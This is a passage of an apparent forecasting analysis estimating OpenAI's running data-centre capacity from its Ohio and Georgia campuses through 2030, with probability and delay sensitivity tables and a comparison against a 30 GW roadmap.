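| Ohio, second | 3.45 GW | 2029–2030 | 70% | 12 months | 0 | 1.21 GW |
| Ohio, third | 3.75 GW | 2031–2032 | 50% | 18 months | 0 | 0 |
| Georgia, first | 0.3 GW | 2028 | 85% | 9 months | 0.06 GW | 0.26 GW |
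| Georgia, second | 1.1 GW | 2029–2030 | 75% | 12 months | 0 | 0.41 GW |
| Georgia, third | 1.1 GW | 2031–2032 | 60% | 18 months | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.5 GW | | | | 0.42 GW | 2.6 GW |

The planned total is 1.1 GW by the end of 2028 and about 5.7 GW by the end of 2030, so the expected amounts are a little under half of the planned total on each date. If both campuses had unlimited time, the same probabilities would give an expected 6.8 GW of the 10.5 GW.

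Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which judgments matter most:

| Assumptions | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 0.42 GW | 2.6 GW |
| No delays | 0.98 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Delays twice as long | 0 | 1.0 GW |
| Every stage certain, same delays | 0.48 GW | 3.4 GW |
| Every chance 20 points lower, same delays | 0.33 GW | 1.9 GW |

Removing the delays raises the 2030 estimate by 1.6 GW, and doubling them lowers it by the same amount. Assuming that completion is certain adds only 0.8 GW. A forecaster estimating running capacity should therefore spend more time on the gas plant's schedule than on whether OpenAI will withdraw.

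The 2028 figure is an average, and actual capacity may not be close to it. By that December, Ohio's first stage could easily be either not running at all or running at close to 0.8 GW, and the answer to a question with a 0.5 GW threshold depends on which happens. The expected totals don't depend on whether the stages are independent, but the range around them does. A shortage of money at OpenAI would slow both campuses at once, so 0.7 to 4.5 GW is a sensible range for 2030. If the question counts facility power, all these figures rise by about a quarter to a third.

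### Comparing the sites with the 30 GW roadmap

The expected 2.6 GW from Ohio and Georgia can be set against OpenAI's roadmap of 30 GW by 2030. The plans with known sizes, in approximate IT power, are:

| Source of capacity | GW by end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Computing already available in 2025 | 1.9 |
| Seven American Stargate sites, less what was running in 2025 | 7 |
| Amazon contract | 2 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 |
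| Ohio and Georgia, expected | 2.6 |
| Total | About 14.5 |

OpenAI's $250 billion contract with Microsoft would add about 3 GW if spent over five years at $16 billion per gigawatt per year, though some of that capacity may already be in the first row. That would bring the total to 17 or 18 GW, or about 21 GW if Ohio and Georgia were exactly on schedule. The chip agreements don't add to the total, because the chips have to go into buildings such as these.

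At least 9 GW of the roadmap would therefore have to come from sites or contracts that OpenAI hasn't announced or given a size. A campus that breaks ground in 2028 could still contribute, but it would need power, which is scarce, and delays will keep some of the listed projects' capacity from running by the end of 2030. Allowing for both, a forecast of OpenAI's running capacity at that date should start between 15 and 20 GW. The 30 GW is better read as a target for what OpenAI will have under contract.
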